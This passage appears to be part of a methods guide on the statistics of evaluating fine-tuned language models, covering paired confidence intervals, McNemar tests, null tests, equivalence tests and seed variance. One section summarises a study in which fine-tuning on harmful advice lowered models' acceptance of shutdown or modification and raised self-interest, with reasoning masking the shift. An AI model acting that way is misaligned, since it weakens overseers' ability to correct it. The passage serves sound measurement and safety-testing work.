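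The results for graded scores are less dramatic. If the developer collected several replies per prompt and averaged them, each prompt would have a rate between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. For such data Arawjo recommends the logit-t interval, which converts the average to an unbounded scale, calculates an interval on that scale and converts its ends back. Its average coverage was 95% at every sample size. The ordinary t interval, which uses the familiar formula with a multiplier slightly above 1.96, had the same average coverage, so a developer who already uses it has little reason to switch. The ordinary t interval was riskier for paired ratings on a five-point scale, where its coverage fell to 74% in the worst scenario, against 89% for logit-t. For these ratings Arawjo prefers a different Bayesian interval, which was narrower.

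### A disagreement about the Bayesian method

Bowyer and colleagues recommend their paired Bayesian method for small before-and-after comparisons. They also say that the alternatives they propose perform no worse than normal-approximation intervals in large samples. Arawjo disputes both claims and prefers the Bonett–Price interval.

Some of the evidence against the Bayesian method is weak. In its worst scenario, its coverage was 89.0%, against 91.7% for Bonett–Price. With 300 data sets per scenario, each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the gap could easily be chance. The Bayesian intervals were also wrong more often when the true gain was zero, but only 2.3% of the time, well under 5%. The rate for Bonett–Price was lower, at 1.2%, partly because its intervals are wider than necessary, which also makes them miss more real gains.

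A more serious objection, from Arawjo, is that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 prompts. This may be because it relies on a fixed number of random guesses. The method draws 10,000 guesses at the two models' failure rates and the correlation between them, weights each guess by how well it would predict the observed two-by-two table, and calculates the interval from the weighted guesses. As the number of prompts grows, fewer guesses fit the data, so the ends of the interval depend on only a few of them. Drawing more guesses should fix this. Bowyer and colleagues tested their method only up to 100 prompts, so their simulations would not have revealed the problem.

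They also offer a simpler version that ignores the pairing. In the running example it gives an interval of about −2 to 22 points, almost the same as if the two models had been tested on separate prompts. With 120 prompts, Bonett–Price is the more practical choice because anyone can check it with a pocket calculator. However, the Bayesian method also gives a direct probability that the tuned model is better, for readers willing to accept its prior.

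### Four versions of the same test

McNemar's test is the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes. It treats the 36 changed prompts as tosses of a fair coin, and statisticians have several ways to turn the 24-to-12 split into a P value.

The large-sample version divides the difference by the square root of the sum, (24 − 12)/√36 = 2.0, and compares the result with the normal curve. A traditional variant first subtracts 1 from the difference, as a "continuity correction". The exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities of a 24 to 12 split and every more extreme split, in both directions. The mid-p version differs only in counting half the probability of the observed split. A split of exactly 24 to 12 has a probability of 1.8% in each direction, so the mid-p value is 1.8 percentage points lower than the exact one.

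*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares these tests in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. It calculates false-positive rates from every possible table instead of simulating, so the rates have no random error. The rates below are for 65 to 100 pairs, the range closest to the developer's 120.

| Version of the test | P value in the running example | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate |
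|---|---|---|---|
| Large-sample | 0.046 | 4.76% | 5.35% |
| With continuity correction | 0.067 | 2.49% | 3.57% |
| Exact | 0.065 | 2.63% | 3.67% |
| Mid-p | 0.047 | 4.16% | 4.95% |

The exact test is overcautious because the number of improved prompts has to be a whole number. With 36 changed prompts, a split of 24 to 12 gives a p-value of 0.065 and the next split, 25 to 11, gives 0.029, so a 5% cut-off produces a false-positive rate of only 2.9%. The mid-p test also counts 24 to 12 as significant, which raises the rate to 6.5% when exactly 36 prompts change. But with 35 changed prompts its rate is 4.1%, and because the number of changed prompts varies from sample to sample, the rates above and below 5% average out. The mid-p test's overall rate did not exceed 5% in any of the 9,595 scenarios, though unlike the exact test, it doesn't guarantee this.

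The exact test is cautious, so it needs more data. To detect a 25-point difference with 80% power, Fagerland and colleagues needed 49 pairs on average with the exact test and 43 with mid-p. They advise against ever using the exact test or the continuity correction, and Arawjo likewise recommends mid-p for yes-or-no outcomes.

Different tests of the same data commonly give P values on either side of 0.05. Fagerland and colleagues cite a study of 161 cancer patients in which 16 gained a complete response after further treatment and 6 lost one. The large-sample P value was 0.033, the mid-p value 0.035 and the exact value 0.053. Larger samples bring the tests closer together, although a result can fall near the cut-off at any sample size. With 500 prompts, Kotawala found that every version had a false-positive rate within 1.1 percentage points of 5%.

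A reader should treat 0.047 and 0.065 as the same evidence, because changing the result for one prompt affects the P value more than the choice of test does. The mid-p value would have been 0.099 if one of the 24 improved prompts had got worse instead, and 0.020 if one of the 12 worsened prompts had improved. The data give modest evidence of some gain but leave its size very uncertain. The developer must not calculate all four P values and report the lowest. Choosing the mid-p test before collecting the data avoids that temptation.

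Even recommended methods can disagree when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the baseline fails on 5 of 100 prompts and the tuned model on none. The mid-p value is 0.031 and the exact value is 0.063. The ordinary interval is 0.7 to 9.3 points and the Bonett–Price interval is −0.1 to 9.9. Five changed results are too few to show whether the tuning reduced failures, whichever formula is used. The developer needs more prompts, preferably of a kind that often triggers the behaviour in the baseline.

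### Testing many models or behaviours at once

Comparing several training recipes or tracking several behaviours gives a developer more chances of a lucky result. The usual remedy is to control the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the comparisons.

For intervals, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction. With m comparisons, it changes the level of each interval from 95% to 0.95 to the power of 1/m, so that if the comparisons were independent, all m intervals would contain their true values 95% of the time. For ten comparisons, the level of each interval rises to 99.5% and the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.80. If the developer's result were one of ten such comparisons, its Bonett–Price interval would run from −4.1 to 23.8 points instead of from 0.1 to 19.6. In simulations with 3 to 20 models, Šidák intervals for yes-or-no outcomes all contained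 their true values about 98% of the time. This is above the 95% target partly because the Bonett–Price interval is already conservative.

For P values, the simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the 0.05 cut-off by the number of comparisons. Other corrections use the relationships between comparisons of the same models. Shaffer's procedure, for example, uses the logical relationships. With three models there are three pairs, so the smallest P value has to fall below 0.05/3. If it does, and shows that models A and B differ, model C can't be equal to both, so at most one of the remaining two pairs can be truly equal and the cut-off for those pairs returns to 0.05.

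The Romano–Wolf procedure estimates the correlations from the data. It repeatedly resamples the prompts, keeping all the models' results on each prompt together, and each time records the largest difference that chance produces among all the pairs, measured in standard errors. An observed difference counts as real if it exceeds 95% of those largest chance differences. The procedure then sets aside the pairs that passed and repeats the test on the rest with a lower threshold. Arawjo recommends it for 30 prompts or more. With 10 prompts from real benchmarks, its family-wise error rate was 7.8%. If any model has fewer than five cases of the rarer outcome, as will happen in many safety tests, Arawjo recommends using Shaffer's procedure for all the comparisons instead.

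The choice of correction for multiple comparisons makes little difference. In the synthetic yes-or-no data, the best model had a significant lead over every other model 21.0% of the time with Bonferroni and 22.8% of the time with either Shaffer or Romano–Wolf. A developer working in a simple spreadsheet therefore loses little by using Bonferroni.

Whether to correct at all makes a much larger difference to the number of prompts needed. Kotawala calculated that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies that number by 2.11. On a public leaderboard, the correction raised the number of comparisons with too few questions from 11 of 40 to 14. Checking the result repeatedly while adding prompts, and stopping once it becomes significant, also raises the risk of a false positive. A test that stays valid under such checking needed 2.15 times as many questions on a benchmark of about 12,000.

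These corrections account only for the comparisons the developer includes. Kotawala therefore defined the sets of comparisons before looking at any P values. If a developer tries ten recipes and reports the best as though it were the only one, no correction applied to that result can account for the other nine.

### Assumptions built into the simulated data

A simulation tests a procedure only on the process that generated the data. Arawjo used real benchmark results as well as synthetic ones, which guards against unrealistic score distributions. But the prompts in each small test were still drawn at random from the population used to calculate the true value. The coverage figures above don't account for the fact that a developer's hand-written objections are not drawn this way.

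Independence between prompts is another assumption. Bowyer and colleagues did simulate clustered questions, but only for a single model's score. In small samples, both the ordinary normal interval and the one with clustered standard errors fell short of their nominal coverage. Only a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate, varying around an overall rate, reached it. Again, the simulated data came from the same kind of model as the Bayesian analysis. The clustering was also very strong. By their formula, half the simulated tests had an intra-cluster correlation above about 0.59. Clustered standard errors may do better when clustering is milder, but this experiment can't show that.

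None of the paired methods above handles clustered prompts, which the developer has if the 120 prompts are 20 questions in 6 paraphrases each. The developer could reasonably average the six differences for each question and calculate an ordinary t interval from the 20 averages. With so few averages, the multiplier is 2.09 instead of 1.96, which widens the interval from (−5.2, 25.2) to about (−6.3, 26.3) points. The developer could test this approach by simulating repeated samples of 20 questions, with a correlation of 0.3 between paraphrases of the same question. The result would depend on the correlation, which is hard to estimate well from only 20 questions, so the simulation should cover a range of values.

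## Measuring an unchanged model twice

Suppose the developer tests the unchanged baseline again on the same 120 prompts, and 23 outcomes change, some from holding firm to giving in and others the reverse. Both samples came from the same model, so the true difference is zero and all 23 changes are reply noise. From this comparison, called a null test, the developer can work out how much of the 4.9-point standard error comes from the replies and how much from the choice of prompts, which the original two-by-two table couldn't show.

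### Splitting the variance

If a model gives in to an objection with probability p, one reply has variance p(1 − p) and two replies differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the variance is half the rate at which two replies differ. The baseline's two replies differed on 23 of 120 prompts, which gives an average variance of 0.096 per reply. Dividing by 120 gives the reply noise in the baseline's overall rate, about 8 squared percentage points. If a null test on the tuned model gives the same figure, reply noise contributes about 16 squared points to the variance of the gain. The total variance is 24.2 (the standard error of 4.9 points, squared before rounding), which leaves 8.2 for variation between prompts.

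This subtraction relies on the law of total variance, which also underlies Miller's formula for extra replies. For a paired difference it is:

variance of the difference = variance across prompts of the expected difference + average variance of the difference on a fixed prompt

The expected difference on a prompt is how much the fine-tuning changed the chance of giving in there. Its variation across prompts is prompt noise, and the other term is reply noise. The two models answer independently, so their reply noise adds up. With k replies per prompt from each model:

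variance of the gain = 8.2 + (8 + 8)/k

| Replies per prompt from each model | Standard error | Minimum detectable gain | Standard error for these 120 prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 13.8 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 11.3 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 2.9 | 8.0 | 0 |

If the gain stayed at 10 points with ten replies per prompt, its interval would run from 3.9 to 16.1 points instead of 0.4 to 19.6. The chance of detecting a true 10-point gain would rise from 53% to 89%. But ten replies per prompt from each model means 2,400 replies, while about 296 fresh prompts with one reply from each model would give the same precision with 592. Repeating replies makes sense mainly when good prompts are scarce or when the claim is only about these prompts.

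The null test's standard error is only 4.0 points, because an unchanged model has no prompt noise when compared with itself. A threshold based on null results can therefore be slightly too low for judging fine-tuning. A developer might call a change real if it exceeds 7.8 points in either direction, since 95% of null results fall within that range. If the fine-tuning helped on some prompts and hurt equally on others, that rule would give a false positive about 11% of the time instead of 5%.

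### How noisy replies are in practice

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise in more than 100,000 comparisons between pairs of models. Where the data included several replies per question, Wang split the noise into prompt noise and reply noise, and reply noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error due to the replies. Wang's explanation is that the same questions are hard for models trained on similar data by similar methods. Pairing cancels much of the noise from this shared difficulty, but it can't cancel the randomness in the replies.

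Pairing and averaging therefore work best together. HumanEval, a programming test, has only 164 problems. If two models each solve about half of them, the difference between their scores must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one reply per problem. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Wang's other main example compares two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-repair tasks. With pairing and a single attempt per task, the runs were 1.7 standard errors apart. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) raised this to 3.5. Checkpoints are slightly different models, so averaging them also smooths out small fluctuations in training. The result therefore describes a stretch of training. A developer who wants to measure one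 finished model would do better to average repeated replies from that model.

Wang also found, as a rule of thumb, that the paired standard error of a difference is often close to the standard error of one model's score. For the running example the rule gives 4.5 points, not far from 4.9. But it can fail for a lightly tuned model. In the Amharic test of DeepSeek-V3.1, where six answers improved and none got worse, the rule gives 4.3 points and the paired formula gives 2.4. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the same proportions may not hold for behaviours such as giving in to a user.

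Developers already run some tests several times. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes three runs of each model on each benchmark. Almost 90% of the results had a standard deviation below 1 point, but on one benchmark with 100 questions it averaged 3.1 points. These figures measure only reply noise, because every run used the same questions. Three totals give only a rough estimate of that noise. In Wang's simulated test with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate based on the five totals had about 500 times the variance of one based on the replies to each question.

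The variance of the averages across prompts overstates prompt noise, because an average of a few replies still contains some reply noise. To correct for this, the developer has to subtract the reply variance divided by k, the number of replies per prompt. Without this correction, estimates of prompt noise on MATH500 from five replies per question were typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

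Lowering the temperature does not solve this problem. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, reply noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and prompt noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same, much as Miller's argument predicts. Even a temperature of zero leaves some reply noise in long tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found standard deviations above 1.5 points between runs at temperature zero.

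### What an average over replies leaves out

An average over many replies estimates how often the model behaves in a certain way. That is the right quantity if a user will see one reply, but it can mislead if the product uses the replies differently. Wang imagines two models, one that answers each question correctly 60% of the time and another that does so 90% of the time. If the product takes a majority vote over many replies, both models' accuracy approaches 100%, and the 30-point gain disappears.

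The average also doesn't show how failures are distributed across prompts. A model that gives in one time in ten on every prompt has the same average rate as a model that always gives in on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest. A user can escape a failure by retrying only with the first model. The developer can tell the two apart by sampling repeated replies and looking at the rate for each prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that models with broadly similar results in shallow safety tests could differ more in their failure rates under repeated sampling.

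Finally, enough replies will make almost any difference on a fixed set of prompts statistically significant. If one model gives in on 60% of attempts at every prompt and the other on 61%, the developer can collect enough replies to be sure of that 1-point difference, even if it is too small to matter.

### A test built around null tests

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applied these ideas to changes in behaviour after fine-tuning. The test has 30 questions about self-interest (whether a model declines resources or access its task doesn't require) and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these questions comes in 6 paraphrases. The test also has 35 harmful requests, without paraphrases. Each model answers every prompt twice, and a judge from another model family labels the replies as aligned or not.

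Kaplan ran the null test on 40 combinations of model, fine-tuning and settings. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. It excluded zero in 1 case for the questions about oversight and in none for the harmful requests. This is reassuring, but 40 cases are too few to confirm a 5% error rate precisely. If the true rate were 10%, two or fewer exclusions would still occur about 22% of the time.

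A test that always showed zero change would also pass, so Kaplan checked that its test could detect known changes. The study fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, on 6,000 replies to medical questions, varying the share that gave subtly harmful advice from 0% to 100%. It compared the results with those of the model tuned only on correct advice, to separate the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning in general. The table shows how many points the rate of aligned replies on self-interest fell.

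| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall with reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Fall with reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |

With reasoning off, the model's behaviour changed steadily as the share of harmful training data rose, but with reasoning on, the same weights seemed unaffected until the data were almost entirely harmful. In a separate experiment on the model trained on 75% harmful data, about 256 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning were enough to reduce the fall from 21 points to 5. It is not clear why. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly, or reasoning may give the original safety training more influence. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide part of the change, though Kaplan considers that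 result less certain.

A precise confidence interval applies only to the settings used in the test. If some users will run the model with its reasoning shortened or switched off, a test with full reasoning could miss a very large change in behaviour.

Kaplan's design also guards against selecting lucky results. A preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour found no detectable change in the overall score, although self-interest fell by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new self-interest questions instead of reporting that drop, and the new estimate was a drop of 12 points.

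### Where the noise came from

When the judge labelled the same replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. In comparisons of single replies, randomness in the tested models accounted for 73% to 96% of the variance and inconsistency in the judge for 2% to 16%. Real differences between questions made up the rest, at most 25%. Kaplan concludes that a developer who wants more precision should write more questions instead of looking for a better judge.

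Despite those shares, adding questions would help more than collecting more replies to the same ones. Each self-interest question already had twelve replies per model, which average out most of the randomness within a question. In the comparison with the largest change, the correlation between replies to the same question tripled the variance. By a rough calculation from Kaplan's figures, about three quarters of the variance left after averaging came from differences between questions, and only more questions would reduce that part.

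The minimum detectable change on self-interest was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model without a reasoning phase. It was lower for Qwen with reasoning on because that model gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, and rates so close to 100% vary little, but they also leave little room to measure an improvement. To detect a 5-point change in the other two setups, Kaplan would need 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. For the 35 harmful requests, the minimum detectable change was 11 to 23 points, so a safety test of that size could easily miss a serious deterioration.

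Kaplan's intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples the 30 questions, keeping all the paraphrases of each together. These intervals may be too narrow, as bootstrap intervals from small samples often were in Arawjo's simulations. The problem should be smaller for Kaplan's 30 units, which are averages of several replies, than for single yes-or-no outcomes. But with reasoning on, Qwen was aligned on nearly every question, so many of the differences would be exactly zero, and the bootstrap performs worst in that situation.

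The null tests can't show whether the intervals are too narrow, because intervals that are too narrow need not produce extra false positives, as in the simulations. The true difference in a null test is also zero on every question, so the test can't check whether the interval accounts for fine-tuning affecting some questions more than others. Kaplan did not simulate the coverage of the intervals. The 30-point and 43-point falls are far too large for this to matter, but the results near zero deserve more caution. A developer repeating the study could calculate a t interval from the 30 question averages as a check, and simulate its coverage at a rate near 95%.

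### How to support a claim of no change

Developers often want to show that fine-tuning left a behaviour unchanged, for example that a model trained to resist mistaken objections still accepts valid ones. A common mistake is to report "no change" because an ordinary test found no significant difference. A non-significant result can also mean that the test was too small. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

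A finite sample can show that a change is smaller than some limit, but not that it is exactly zero. The researcher first chooses an equivalence bound, such as 5 points in either direction, and then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall of at least 5 points and the other to rule out a rise of that size. If both succeed at the 5% level, the researcher can claim that any change is smaller than 5 points. A shortcut is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the bounds, using 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

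Two of Kaplan's comparisons found no significant change in self-interest. For Qwen with 75% harmful data and reasoning on, the 90% interval ran from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 0.9, which supports a claim that any change was no larger than 5 points. For Llama tuned on correct advice, the interval ran from a fall of 8.6 points to a rise of 4.2, which doesn't rule out a fall large enough to worry about.

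A change can also be significant and still lie within the bounds, which means it is probably real but too small to matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend deriving the bound from a practical question, such as the smallest difference that would change a decision, and explaining the choice. Researchers should choose the bound before seeing the data, because otherwise they can pick one that the interval satisfies. Kaplan admits that the 5-point bound in the drift study was not fixed in advance, but reports the full interval, which at least lets readers apply their own bound.

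Equivalence tests need a lot of data. In the running example, suppose the developer compared the baseline with itself on 120 prompts, with one reply per prompt in each sample. The standard error would be 4.0 points and the 90% interval would extend 6.6 points to either side. Even a measured difference of exactly zero could not support a bound of 5 points. For an 80% chance of success when the true change is zero, the number of prompts has to be:

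n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × variance of the differences / bound²

The 1.28 replaces the usual 0.84 because either of the two tests can fail, so each is allowed only a 10% risk of failing, half of the 20% total. Testing an unchanged model would take about 660 prompts. If tuning changed 30% of outcomes, equally in both directions, it would take about 1,030.

Published claims of equivalence rarely meet such a standard. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a model compressed to run more cheaply performs as well as the original, and found that none had stated a numerical bound in advance. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems, but 9.1% of the answers were right in the first version and wrong in the second, and 8.5% were wrong in the first and right in the second. Singh calculates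 that a bound of 2 points would require 2,730 problems for 80% power. That calculation uses 0.84 where Lakens's formula has 1.28, so 2,730 problems would give only about 60% power, and 80% would require about 3,780.

Changed answers also need to be compared with a null test, because even an unchanged model changes some of its answers when it is sampled again. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, the source of the drift test's method, Kaplan (2026) sampled an unmodified model twice on 40 hard mathematics and programming problems. The two answers were both right or both wrong on only 31 of them.

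### Changes in the test setting

A null test covers only the sources of noise that differ between its two samples. If the developer takes both samples on one server within an hour, the test can't measure the noise added by running the baseline in March on one machine and the tuned model in May on another.

In the drift study, Kaplan found that the unmodified Qwen's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers. One difference was 2.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.6. It almost disappeared when Kaplan excluded replies that took no clear position, so how the judge handled ambiguous replies may explain part of it. Hardware can also change the replies themselves. In the earlier study, Kaplan ran the same model at temperature zero on two machines, and the outputs diverged after a few hundred tokens because the machines added numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

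This weakens the finding of no change with reasoning on. Qwen with 75% harmful data and the model it was compared with ran on different servers, and the bound of 2.9 points doesn't include that variation. An additional 3-point shift would take the bound past 5 points. In the experiment that limited the amount of reasoning, the models shared a server, and there was a detectable fall of 4.4 points even with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. That experiment also treated very long reasoning differently, so the server may not explain the different result. Either way, a fall of about this size would still be far smaller than the 30-point fall.

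The setting matters more for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes tests of the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six limits on memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Increasing resources up to about three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes and did not change the score significantly. Further increases let the model solve tasks in ways that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

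Anthropic advises scepticism about differences below 3 points between coding agents unless the setups are documented and matched. That threshold doesn't apply to the developer's 120 objections, because chat replies don't involve installing software and running out of memory, as a coding agent's tasks can. Matching the setups still helps, so the developer should run the baseline and the tuned model on the same server during the same period, alternating between them. If the baseline's results are old, running it again takes little effort and shows whether its score has changed.

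### Errors that a null test can't detect

Both samples in a null test come from the same trained model, so the test does not measure run noise. If the tuned model's 30% rate came from a lucky random seed, a second sample from the same model would still be close to 30%.

A null test can't reveal a judge's blind spots either. The judge that overlooks the tuned model giving in after a paragraph of balanced discussion will do so about equally often in two samples from that model. Both models' null tests will come out near zero, even though the 10-point gain between them is false. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that the share of one model's replies judged harmful, for DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording of the judge's instructions. A null test would give an average difference of zero with any of those wordings.

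Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they are the same for both models. A null test can't check that condition, because it measures the same model twice.

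## Retraining with other seeds and with control data

The tuned model in the running example came from one training run, and testing that model further can't show how a second run would have turned out. To find out, the developer has to train again with the same data and settings but a different random seed.

The seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. In fine-tuning, it sets the order of the training examples, including which ones are processed together and which come last. It also sets the starting values of any new parameters. In LoRA, a widely used method that freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter, part of the adapter starts at random values. In reinforcement learning, the seed also affects the replies the model generates during training, and different replies lead to different rewards and updates. DPO doesn't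 have this source of randomness because it trains on fixed pairs of replies.

Resampling the prompts can't show how much the result depends on the training seed. Suppose a lucky seed made the tuned model 5 points less likely to give in on every prompt. A bootstrap only redraws from the 120 outcomes that model produced, so the 5 points are present in every resample and add nothing to the spread. Fresh prompts wouldn't help either, because the same model would answer them.

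### Three runs of a Greek fine-tune

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, published in August 2026, compared data sets and recipes for several weeks before checking how much a single recipe's scores varied. It then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set the adapter's starting values and the order of the data. The test questions stayed the same and the model always picked its most likely next word, so any difference in scores had to come from training. The three scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

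The standard deviation is 4.4 points. To compare two recipes with 90% power, the study uses this formula for the number of seeds per recipe:

seeds = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × standard deviation / effect)²

The 2 accounts for run noise in both recipes. The largest effect from any single comparison in the project was 6.3 points, which would take about 11 seeds per recipe to confirm. An effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. The researchers lacked the resources for either number of seeds, and withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

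Those seed counts are very uncertain. With three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the number of seeds needed to detect the 6.3-point effect could be anywhere from 3 to about 400. The experiment does show that a difference of a few points between two single runs of this kind is weak evidence.

The scores also look more like the result of an occasional failure than like even scatter. In the low run, the model scored 35.6 on logic questions, against 56.2 and 54.0 in the other two, and failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3%. If a third of runs fail this way, a set of three will contain no failures about 30% of the time. Its scores will then agree closely and give a narrow interval around an average that is too high.

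Two other measures varied little between runs. In all three, the model reasoned in Greek when the question was in Greek, as it was trained to do, and the median length of its reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words. The study concludes that behavioural measures were stable where accuracy was not. The lengths are better evidence for this than the language measure, which was at its maximum and had little room to vary. But failing to use the requested format is also a behaviour, and its rate ranged from 3% to 41%. A developer therefore can't assume that the rate at which a model gives in to users is stable just because it isn't an accuracy score, and has to measure how much that rate varies between runs.

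The figure of 4.4 points also does not apply directly to DPO, because it comes from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The model was also a mixture of experts, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each word. A different seed may change which sub-networks are trained, and the study did not include a model without this design for comparison.

### How much preference tuning varies

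Results have varied less across the repeated runs of preference tuning published so far. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct a short text from another model's internal activations, first by supervised training and then by DPO. A judge scored how well the reconstruction preserved the text's gist and details. They repeated the main experiment with five seeds and calculated the gain from DPO within each seed. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average gain was 8.9 points for gist (standard deviation 1.0) and 7.0 points for detail (standard deviation 0.9).

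One can calculate a t interval for the recipe from such results by treating each run's gain as a single observation. The standard error is the standard deviation of the gains divided by the square root of the number of runs. The multiplier is larger than 1.96 because a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. It depends on the degrees of freedom, which for a simple average is the number of runs minus one. For five runs the multiplier is 2.78, which gives intervals of 7.7 to 10.1 points for gist and 5.9 to 8.1 for detail. Both intervals are well above zero, so a lucky seed doesn't explain these gains.

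With only three runs, the multiplier is 4.30. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) used three seeds to compare its method, GAPO, with SimPO, an established relative of DPO. Before each update, GAPO shifts the model's weights slightly in the direction that most weakens the preferences in the current batch. It then trains less on the pairs whose preference weakened most, since those may be mislabelled. The paper measured the model's win rate against a reference model, adjusted for reply length.

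| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAPO | 33.89 | 34.34 | 35.30 | 34.51 |
| SimPO | 30.44 | 30.88 | 33.01 | 31.44 |
| Gain | 3.45 | 3.46 | 2.29 | 3.07 |

The standard deviation of the three gains is 0.67, so the standard error is 0.39 and the interval runs from 1.4 to 4.7 points. This calculation pairs the runs by seed, which makes sense if each seed gives both methods the same data order. Both methods' scores rise from seed 1 to seed 3, but with three pairs that could easily be a coincidence. Without pairing, the interval is about 0.2 to 5.9. Both intervals favour GAPO, but the size of its advantage is much less certain.

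Cho and colleagues ran a fourth pair with seed 42, but report it separately because they had used that seed while developing GAPO. Its scores, 35.70 and 32.10, are the ones in the paper's main results. Researchers developing a method keep the settings that score well, and some of those settings score well only because they happen to suit the seed in use. For example, in a comparison of four sizes for GAPO's shift in weights, the best beat the next best by 0.8 points in unadjusted win rate. That win rate had a standard deviation of 0.48 across the fresh seeds with the settings unchanged, so a gap of 0.8 between two single runs could well be due to chance. Results from the development seed are therefore likely to overstate the method's benefit. Including seed 42 would have narrowed the interval and shifted it upward, to 2.2 to 4.2 points. The overstatement seems mild here, since the gain was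 3.6 points with seed 42 and averaged about half a point less with the fresh seeds.

The amount of run noise also depends on the training method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three models on survey answers that mixed the majority opinions of US Democrats and Republicans in eleven proportions. They then measured how often each model sided with the Democrats, and repeated this with three seeds. The typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 1.2 to 7.6 points across the models and methods.

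| Training sequence | Standard deviation between seeds, in points |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 2.3 to 4.2 |
| Supervised training, then DPO | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 2.5 to 6.4 |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning, then DPO | 1.8 to 7.6 |

Adding DPO to supervised training lowered the run noise in all three models. Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can raise it because the model samples its own answers during training. DPO does not always give stable results, however. The training sequence in the last row also ended in DPO, and it produced both the highest figure and one of the lowest.

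They also show how to get a better estimate from few seeds, by pooling the variances from all eleven mixtures instead of relying on the standard deviation of one mixture's three runs. If the mixtures were independent and equally noisy, pooling would give 22 degrees of freedom instead of 2, and the true standard deviation would probably lie between 0.8 and 1.4 times the estimate, a far narrower range than three runs allow. The real improvement is smaller for the longer training sequences, because all eleven final models with a given seed started from the same earlier checkpoint, so an unusual checkpoint would affect all of them.

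### Five runs of the running example

Suppose the developer trains four more models with new seeds, tests them on the same 120 prompts and compares each with the original baseline replies. The five gains, rounded to whole points, are 10, 3, 14, 8 and 10.

After three runs, the average gain is 9 points and the standard deviation is 5.6. The standard error is 3.2 and the multiplier is 4.30, so the interval is −4.8 to 22.8. After five runs, the average is still 9, but the standard deviation is 4.0, the standard error is 1.8 and the multiplier is 2.78, so the interval is 4.0 to 14.0. The interval is narrower partly by luck, because the last two gains were close to the average. But even if the standard deviation had been 4.0 both times, going from three runs to five would have halved the interval's width.

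This interval is narrower than the original 0.4 to 19.6, even though it allows for an extra source of error, because it leaves out two others. All five models answered the same prompts, so if these 120 objections happen to suit the fine-tuning, all five gains are too high and the spread between them doesn't show it. All five gains also start from the same 48 baseline failures. If the baseline had given in on only 43 prompts at a second attempt, every gain would have been about 4 points smaller. The interval of 4.0 to 14.0 is therefore valid only for these prompts and these baseline replies.

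### Combining run noise with prompt noise

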